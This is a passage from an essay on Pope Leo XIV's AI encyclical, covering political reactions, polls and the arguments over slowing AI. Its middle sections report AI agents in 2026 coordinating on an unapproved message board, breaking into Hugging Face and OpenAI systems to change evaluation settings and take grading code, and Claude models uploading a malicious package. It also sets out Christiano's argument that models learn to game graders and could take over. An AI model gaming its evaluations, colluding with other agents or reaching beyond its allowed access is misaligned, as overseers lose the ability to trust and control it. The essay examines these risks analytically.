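Press reports have blurred the difference. *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described the encyclical as calling for a slowdown of the technology, which is broader than the wording of paragraph 106. In *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an analysis for the Jesuit magazine *America*, Wysocki (2026) wrote that Leo had been talking about an "A.I. pause" long before the September debate about it. If Wysocki was referring to paragraph 106, "pause" is too strong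 a word.

Leo spoke about AI at the Vatican on 24 September 2026, when he received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Holy See's scientific academy, during its plenary session. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) described his warnings dramatically, but the dangers he listed were more specific. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) mentioned surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, AI's heavy use of energy and water, and cyber tools and autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards. He also hoped that AI would improve the treatment of disease, strengthen food and energy systems and deepen people's understanding of the universe.

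In his remarks on AI there, Leo did not ask for a pause. He said, much as Paul VI had, that people's capacity to govern wisely must grow with their power to transform the world. On climate change, he asked for prevention, because "we cannot respond to these challenges only after disaster has already struck". Supporters of a pause reason the same way about AI, though Leo was talking about heatwaves and floods.

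Four days later, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. Leo replied that this was a problem "we need to sit down and talk about". He said that he was not in panic mode and could still sleep at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) also reported both his calm and his warning against dismissing the risks.

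In these statements, Leo treats the fear of losing control of AI as reasonable. He asks for slower adoption, rigorous evaluation, regulation and talks, but he does not ask developers to stop. This leaves a gap in his position, because a laboratory could lose control of a model before any hospital or ministry adopts it.

### How fast the models are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete. It measures how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers it could check. It estimated that the time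 horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to roughly 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The pace may not continue, and succeeding half the time is far from reliable. That success rate would be unacceptable for a surgeon, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

METR's figures matter for control because people have to check the models' work, although the figures measure ability, and a very able model might be perfectly obedient. A manager who spends an afternoon reviewing work that would have taken a skilled programmer seven weeks will have to take most of it on trust. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation, so reviewers who are better than the models are becoming harder to find in those fields.

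### The break-ins of July to September

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported the following month, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation, and less to steal the answers.

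On 19 July, five of the agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot".

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt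 at concealment.

Anthropic was judging its own product, and "reckless" is a less damaging verdict than "deceptive", but it did publish a finding against itself. The AI had been told it was in a simulation, which partly excuses its behavior. That excuse weakens if the AI saw evidence that its actions had real effects and continued anyway.

Slower adoption would not have prevented any of this, because the companies were running the tests themselves. The separation between the tests and the outside world failed, and the agents damaged it. Neither investigation reported, in its main findings, any sign that the agents planned to escape human control for good.

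### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day Leo spoke to reporters on his plane, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

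Optimists can point out that the tests found a problem and that OpenAI acted on it despite heavy commercial pressure. Pessimists can point out that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor had passed, and that test results deserve less trust when a model deceives people more often. I think both are right, because the episode is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop a release but poor evidence that its tests would catch every model that should be stopped.

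### The case for expecting loss of control soon

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. *Forbes Australia* reported both remarks in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). ABC News reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned by September that in as little as six months, and probably within a year, AI might be able to seize the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents.

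Christiano's worry starts with training, where developers want a model that helps people but can reward it only for what a grader measures. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the grader checks whether the program passes ten tests. The model gets full marks whether it repairs the program or alters the tests so that the program passes. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the marks. As models become more able, they find more ways to get a high score without doing the work, including ways that people do not notice. For a sufficiently able model, the surest way to a high score might be to take control of the grading and of anyone who could interfere with it.

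The Hugging Face break-in fits the first part of this argument uncomfortably well. The agents looked for how OpenAI would score them, and some changed the evaluation's settings. This is good reason to think that gaming the grader is more than the laboratory curiosity it may have seemed in 2025.

The last part is much less certain. To take over, AI systems would have to keep running when people tried to shut them down, obtain money and computers, and keep doing so despite organised resistance from governments and companies with their own AI. Agents that pursue a test score would not necessarily pursue any of that. Christiano could reply that the agents need only a goal that people might interrupt, not an interest in power for its own sake, and that 700 of them cooperated without anyone asking them to. That seems enough to make a takeover a serious possibility, but it does not establish a timeline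 of three years or any other length.

His account of what training does would look wrong if several generations of increasingly capable models gamed their graders less, in tests that outsiders had designed and the models had not seen in training. A long slowdown in the growth of METR's time horizons would give people more time but would not refute it.

### Why some people think the fear is overstated

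In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the fear that people will lose control of AI. They argue that a model's power depends on its access as well as its ability, and people decide how much access to give it. They add that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and already know how to limit a system's permissions, monitor it and cut it off when it goes wrong. They see controlling AI as a demanding engineering task, similar to controlling other dangerous technology.

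The incidents of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Better isolation would probably have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models would have harmed nobody outside if someone had configured the test correctly. But OpenAI and Anthropic have as much experience with these systems as anyone, and they had good reason to be careful because they were running cybersecurity tests. A safeguard that works only when nobody makes a configuration mistake will fail fairly often. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that developers should add more safeguards, which is how airlines became safe. Airlines learned from crashes, though, and learning that way works only if every failure is small enough to survive.

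Others doubt the motives of those who raise the alarm. President Trump has called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax", and some critics suspect AI companies of raising them to advertise how powerful their products are. Leo rejected that suspicion on the plane, saying he did not think the experts were spreading "fake news" for financial or other benefit. Companies can profit from a reputation for dangerous power, but the break-ins happened regardless of anyone's motives for discussing them, and METR, which investigated the largest one, does not sell models.

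A sceptic of this kind should change his mind if agents kept operating after their developers tried to shut them down, or if break-ins continued after companies fixed how they isolate their tests, because either would mean that ordinary engineering was not keeping up.

### Whether slowing down hands the lead to rivals

ABC News reported that Anthropic and several other large AI companies have called for a slowdown in development so that safety measures can catch up. They have kept developing AI, and would probably say that a company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to competitors, while others would build dangerous models anyway. Trump makes the same argument about countries, and often warns that the United States must stay ahead of China.

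A Catholic AI developer named Sanders went further, saying in a Religion News Service report that AI would not pause, mainly because of geopolitics. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who has worked as a liaison between the Vatican and AI developers, thought the Church should speed up its moral reflection and not use its authority to slow development. In paragraph 106, Leo asks users to be patient and makes no demands of developers, which is compatible with Green's advice.

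Rivalry between countries is a strong argument against one country pausing alone. A country eight months ahead could spend six months on safety and still lead, but a two-year pause would put it 16 months behind. Rivalry is a weaker argument against an agreement in which everyone slows down. The argument also assumes that the country that builds a superintelligent system first would control it. If neither country knows how to do that, building one first is no advantage.

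A joint slowdown would need a way to detect cheating. This would be easier than with autonomous weapons, where a software update can turn a legal drone into an illegal one. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that few companies can make, and satellites can see the buildings and their cooling equipment. But an inspector outside the building cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, so an agreement would have to give inspectors access to the building or to records of how the owners used the chips. Better training methods could also let a cheat train such a model with fewer chips.

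The two governments have taken a very small step. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, and Xi said AI should be "always under human control". Washington and Moscow set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. A similar wait for limits on AI would be far too long if its abilities really double every few months.

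People who cite China as a reason not to slow AI should be open to changing their minds if even a limited trial of inspections succeeded. Supporters of a joint slowdown should lose confidence in it if a government refused all inspection, or if inspectors repeatedly failed to detect training runs in tests.

### Lives lost to late cures

Slowing AI could also delay cures. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and compared blocking AI that could have prevented those deaths to murder. Leo also hopes AI will improve diagnosis and treatment, so the argument has some force even for his supporters.

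Delaying advanced AI would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than the number of deaths AI would have prevented during the delay, divided by the number of people alive. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, and that losing control of AI would, at worst, kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would then have to reduce the chance of that worst outcome by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 1,300. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold for a year's delay would be only 0.75 points, or about 1 in 130.

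Anyone who shares Christiano's view of the risk can easily believe that a year of good safety work could reduce it that much, but someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million cannot, because there is not enough risk to remove. The size of the medical benefit therefore matters less than it first seems, and the argument about cures depends mostly on the argument about control.

Andreessen could still fairly reply to this calculation that a delay may not reduce the risk, and may even increase it, if careful companies stop and careless ones carry on. The deaths from delayed cures would then bring no gain in safety. But a year's delay in AI would probably delay many cures by less than a year, because new drugs also need years of trials in patients. Records of how long AI-designed drugs take to reach patients, and which stage delays them, would help to settle how much harm a slowdown would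 do. A plan from safety researchers for using the extra year would also help.

Slower adoption also does harm, and that harm is easier to count because systems such as Sweden's breast screening program and Waymo's taxis are already in use. Holding back such systems after they have passed good tests would harm people without making a laboratory's agents any easier to control. Leo called for slower adoption "at times", and the time for caution may already have passed for systems like these.

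A slowdown that lasts until a model passes its tests avoids some of these problems. It delays safe models only briefly and unsafe ones for longer, while a pause of fixed length may end before anyone has learned anything. Leo asks for something close to this in paragraph 106, which pairs "rigorous evaluation" with a slower pace. OpenAI imposed such a delay on itself with GPT-6.1 Astra, but no international institution could have blocked the release if the company had decided to go ahead. Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October that the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions to put ethical principles into practice, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

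## How governments, companies and the public have answered the pope

Leo cannot create the international institutions he asked for in October, so he has to persuade people who can. Since he published the encyclical on 25 May 2026, politicians from both American parties have praised it, and some officials and investors have attacked it. There is much less evidence that anyone has changed a decision because of it.

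### Anthropic at the launch

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026). He shared the platform with cardinals, theologians and Christopher Olah, an atheist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The Vatican invited Olah as part of its outreach to technology companies, which it had been meeting for nearly a decade in talks called the Minerva Dialogues. Olah told the audience that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers. He asked for informed critics and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", as CNS reported.

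Some people thought Leo should not have appeared with him, according to the Associated Press report *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel* (Fauria, 2026). A company that sells AI benefits from looking conscientious, and Anthropic was then in dispute with the Defense Department. Others suspected that the company had influenced the encyclical. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* replied that the encyclical criticises companies like Anthropic, and that Anthropic had most likely just advised the Church on how AI works. Leo's complaint that a few people choose the values built into AI applies to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

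The heads of the other large AI companies said little. *The Grand Humbling*, which Christopher Hale wrote for Letters from Leo at the end of the first week, listed Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk as silent. On the day the encyclical was launched, Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity. Altman was describing his business and did not mention the encyclical, though Hale called the remark an unintended answer to the pope. Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, shared the full text and replied "yes" to one passage.

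Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, met Leo in the summer and then wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they would align their technology with the encyclical, according to National Catholic Reporter. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on 26 August that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done".

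### Whether the encyclical made a dent in Washington

On the day of the August address, Hale wrote that the encyclical had already been having an effect in Donald Trump's Washington by early June. He had first made the claim in Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, which cited two events in the days after the encyclical's publication: Vice President JD Vance quoted it to Air Force cadets, and Trump signed an order on AI that he had previously shelved.

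On 28 May, Vance told graduating cadets that he wanted to endorse Leo's concerns about war, and that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" (Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Roundup*). Vance is a Catholic, but he is also a former technology investor who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, so his endorsement carries more weight than one from a long-standing critic of the companies.

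However, Vance told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" of the encyclical, along with summaries, according to another report in National Catholic Reporter. As Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) recalled, he had already said in May 2025 that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was. Vance cited the pope, but his government did not change its policy on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 it still opposed a mandate for a binding ban. His sentence is compatible with that position because the American directive on these weapons is so flexible about what counts as human judgment.

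The order that Trump signed is weaker evidence of Leo's influence, since a president can revive a shelved order for many reasons and the date does not show which one mattered. Close timing can be a coincidence. In September, the day after Leo spoke to reporters about AI on his plane, Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary safety standards, including checks by independent auditors (Scanlon, 2026, in *Washington Letter*). Few people would think Leo's remarks had produced that agreement overnight. The audits are close to the independent oversight Leo wants, but the standards are voluntary, and Trump told *Time* in an interview published on 1 October that he would not "kill a thing based on phony threats".

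Members of Congress have heard about the encyclical. Three theologians spoke about it at a briefing in the Capitol on 17 June, according to Boston College's *Congressional briefing on ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*. The Jesuits' office for federal advocacy sent Congress a guide to the policies Leo suggested, and its secretary, Chris Kellerman, told the magazine America that lawmakers had a "real hunger" for moral guidance. Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was coming up in discussions of children's online safety and labour rules, both in Congress and in state legislatures (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). Most of these sources work to promote Catholic teaching, so they have some incentive to be optimistic about the encyclical's influence.

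Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said she was glad that Leo had called for action to protect minors. In the same statement she praised the Take It Down Act, which Congress had passed a year before the encyclical. The law requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI research at the Brookings Institution, expected the encyclical to influence conversations but doubted that it would lead to legislation.

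"Dent" is a fair word if it means that people in Washington discussed and quoted the encyclical. To show more than that, Hale would need to find someone who changed a vote or added a clause to a bill because of what Leo wrote. Khanna's letters come closest, since he wrote them after meeting the pope and asked for something specific, but he had long been arguing for stronger rules on technology companies.

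Leaders elsewhere have responded politely. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs of the encyclical aloud at a press conference. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who is Catholic, said he would take it on his summer holiday. The European Commission had proposed the European Union's delay to its high-risk AI rules months before the encyclical appeared, so the delay was not a response to Leo.

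### Critics of his view of the technology

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before leaving the White House, made a thoughtful objection from the right. He thinks people are building machines smarter than themselves at the kinds of thinking they care about most, and that this will be a "grand humbling for humanity". In his view, Leo avoids the subject by insisting that AI cannot "really" do various things. Ball wanted the Church to explain where human meaning comes from once machines can think, and complained that it was campaigning for European-style regulation instead.

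Hale replied that most of the encyclical is about those questions, and that accepting the humbling as inevitable is a form of idolatry. Leo gave a better reply at UNESCO in September, when he said that a person's worth does not depend on what he or she can do. If that is right, a machine can outdo people at everything Ball lists without humbling them in the way Ball means. Ball's criticism still applies to readers who take comfort from the encyclical's list of things AI lacks, because some of those limits may be temporary.

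Yuval Levin, of the American Enterprise Institute, was more sympathetic. In an essay for *The New Atlantis*, he called the encyclical a powerful Christian contribution but objected that Leo defined AI mostly by what it is not and hardly dealt with the breakthrough in language that made it so useful. He also thought Leo hinted at idolatry without saying what the idol was. The first complaint seems fair, because a program that can comfort a widow fluently raises questions that a program for scoring loans does not, yet Leo treats them much alike in his argument from conscience.

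Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, doubted that Leo should be speaking about AI. Letters from Leo reported that he told Fox Business he had not realised "tech editorializing" was one of a pope's duties. Leo had partly answered this objection at the launch, where he said that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace experts, but does bring wisdom about what it means to be human. Popes have also written about industry since *Rerum novarum* in 1891, and they did not need technical expertise to say how owners should treat workers.

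Burgum's objection is stronger where Leo's demands depend on how AI works. Leo requires that people be able to retrace how every AI system used in war reached its decisions, but he does not explain how to do it. Whether this is possible with modern AI is a technical question, unlike the moral question of whether a machine may decide to kill.

### Critics of his call for regulation

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, agreed with Leo that AI must serve human dignity. But he asked how anyone would stop governments from using new powers over AI "to censor, surveil, and control citizens". Hale answered that Sacks invests in the companies that regulation would restrain. Those investments are a reason to examine Sacks's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

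The Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits scandals give Sacks some support, since governments ran both systems. But Australia's Robodebt ended after people challenged it in court, so it also supports having independent bodies with power over the state. A regulator that answered only to the president would meet neither Sacks's standard nor Leo's, because Leo wants no single interest to dictate the values in AI systems.

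Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, accused the pope of acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. The serious argument behind the insult is that American rules could let China take the lead in AI. That argument depends on whether the two countries could slow down together.

Regulation may also favour large firms. Vance made this argument in Paris in 2025, when he said governments should be suspicious of big companies that ask for safety rules. A $1 million audit is a small expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up with $2 million. Leo wants to reduce the power of the largest companies, so this ought to worry him. Legislators can limit the problem by applying the most expensive rules only to the most powerful models or the largest developers, though a start-up that builds on one of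 those models may still pay for compliance through higher prices.

A critic could make a similar argument on behalf of the poor. A hospital in Rome can wait for better evidence about a diagnostic program because it has specialists, while a rural clinic without specialists may have to choose between the program and no diagnosis. Leo's phrase about a slower pace "at times" would allow the clinic to use the program. He also fears that poor countries will depend on technology from rich ones, which is a real harm, though probably a smaller one than an untreated disease.

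### Catholics who disagreed with him

The harshest Catholic critic, Matthew Walther, wanted Leo to go further. Walther, who edits the magazine *The Lamp*, wrote in *The New York Times* that AI is "unambiguously evil". The encyclical opens with the Tower of Babel, and The Week's *AI* (2026) reports that Walther accused Leo of missing the point of the story, which is "Don't build it!" Walther thought Leo would have let the builders finish the tower as long as they consulted more people.

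Leo thinks AI can relieve suffering, and the Swedish breast screening trial is a good reason to agree. Walther would have to say either that the women in the AI group should have gone without AI or that such programs are not what he means by AI. He could give the second answer, but then he, like Leo, would have to decide which AI people may build.

Raymond Arroyo, a Catholic broadcaster on EWTN and Fox News, complained that the encyclical rarely mentions sin. Other conservatives objected more to Leo's description of just war theory as outdated than to the passages on AI. Vance said the theory needed updating for new weapons, a much milder claim than Leo's.

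Catholics who work on AI were mostly pleased, according to National Catholic Register's *A Hopeful Document* (2026). Some support also came from outside the Church. *The Guardian* said in an editorial that secular readers could share Leo's message, and Russell Moore, an evangelical writer, took up the pope's fear that people would become more like machines.

### What the polls measured

YouGov polled 1,604 adult US citizens for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, days after the encyclical's launch. It asked whether they agreed with two lightly edited statements from the text. 83% agreed that AI "does not feel joy or pain" and has no inner knowledge of love, work, friendship or responsibility, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering "so long as we do not abandon the very essence of our humanity" (Economist/YouGov, 2026). The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

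In *Poll*, Scanlon reported that these respondents agreed with Pope Leo. But the survey did not attribute the statements to him, so it measured support for the ideas and could not show whether he had persuaded anyone. YouGov (2026) found that people agreed with the statements at similar rates whether they liked or disliked the pope. The second statement is also hard to reject, since few people want to abandon the essence of their humanity.

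The most relevant question, which did not quote Leo, was whether respondents trusted AI to make ethical decisions; 7% said yes and 75% said no. The majority's answer is close to his view of machines and conscience, but the question did not mention weapons or address whether a machine with a better record should decide.

Criticism of AI seems to have been mainstream before Leo's encyclical, although Hale told *Fortune* in August, as Gioino reported, that Leo's religious language takes a left-wing criticism with marginal support and makes it mainstream. In a poll of 9 to 11 May, two weeks before the encyclical, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. In a poll taken just after it, 65% did, including 66% of Republicans. The questions were worded slightly differently, so the polls are weak evidence of a fall, but they show no rise.

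In the June survey, 55% of Americans viewed Leo favourably and 23% unfavourably. Among the 1,848 Catholics in a Pew Research Center survey, 78% viewed him favourably (Smith, 2026, *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*). But the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavourable view had risen from 6% to 22% in less than a year, after Leo and Trump quarrelled over the war with Iran. Neither survey included a question about whether people trusted Leo on AI.

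Poll answers can look very different when the question names the pope. In April YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed more with Leo or with Trump and Vance about Iran. Democrats chose Leo by 85% to 4%, and Republicans chose Trump and Vance by 66% to 10% (YouGov, 2026). Setting the pope against two politicians invites a partisan answer, but arguments about AI regulation in Washington could become similarly partisan.

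### What happened after *Laudato si'*

Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment is the closest test of whether a papal letter changes minds. Researchers knew it was coming, so they could question people before and after it appeared.

Li and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans, with extra Catholics, before and after Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change overall, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, but they were more divided. Knowing about it was associated with more worry among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics, caught between their pope and their political allies, tended to rate Francis as less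 credible on the subject.

This comparison cannot prove that the encyclical divided people, because those who had heard of it probably follow the news more closely, and such people often already have more partisan views. A later study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no direct effect on people's beliefs about whether climate change harms the poor. Those who knew of the encyclical found Francis more credible on climate change, but mainly if they were liberals.

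Other results were more encouraging for Francis. Interviews with the same American Catholics before and after the encyclical found that regular churchgoers became more likely to think climate action was necessary and to trust the scientific evidence. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers and colleagues, 2017) found that his message led people who were already convinced to take some kinds of political action. *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*, by Jacobs, describes an experiment in which people who had briefly seen a photograph of Francis were more likely to consider climate change a moral issue.

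*Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax* reports on an Italian experiment in which attributing the argument for a meat tax to Francis had no significant effect on Catholics' support for the tax. Very religious people supported it slightly less when the message came from him than when they saw a neutral one.

These findings can all be roughly right, because an effect on a small group barely changes a national average. Suppose a quarter of American Catholics attend church regularly and 8% of those regular attenders change their minds. That is 2% of Catholics. Since Catholics are about a fifth of American adults, it is only 0.4% of all American adults, far too few for an ordinary poll to detect. Many people also never hear the message. Only a third of American Catholics in one survey had heard of *Laudato si'*, according to The Catholic Herald (2026). Effects may also fade. YouGov found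 that more Americans accepted human-caused climate change just after the encyclical, but warned that a similar shift after a government report on temperatures earlier that year had soon disappeared.

American views on climate change had already split by party when Francis wrote about it, so conservatives who agreed with him had to break with their own side. Majorities of both parties now think AI is advancing too quickly, which should make Leo's message easier for Republicans to accept. That agreement also leaves him fewer people to persuade, so he may gain more by getting those who already agree to act, as Francis did with some of his supporters.

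That advantage could disappear if Republicans come to see caution about AI as opposition to Trump. Catholic Republicans' growing dislike of Leo suggests how this might happen, since they could treat the pope as less credible, as conservative Catholics did in 2015. Pollsters could watch for this by giving the same statement about AI to two random groups and telling only one that it came from the pope.
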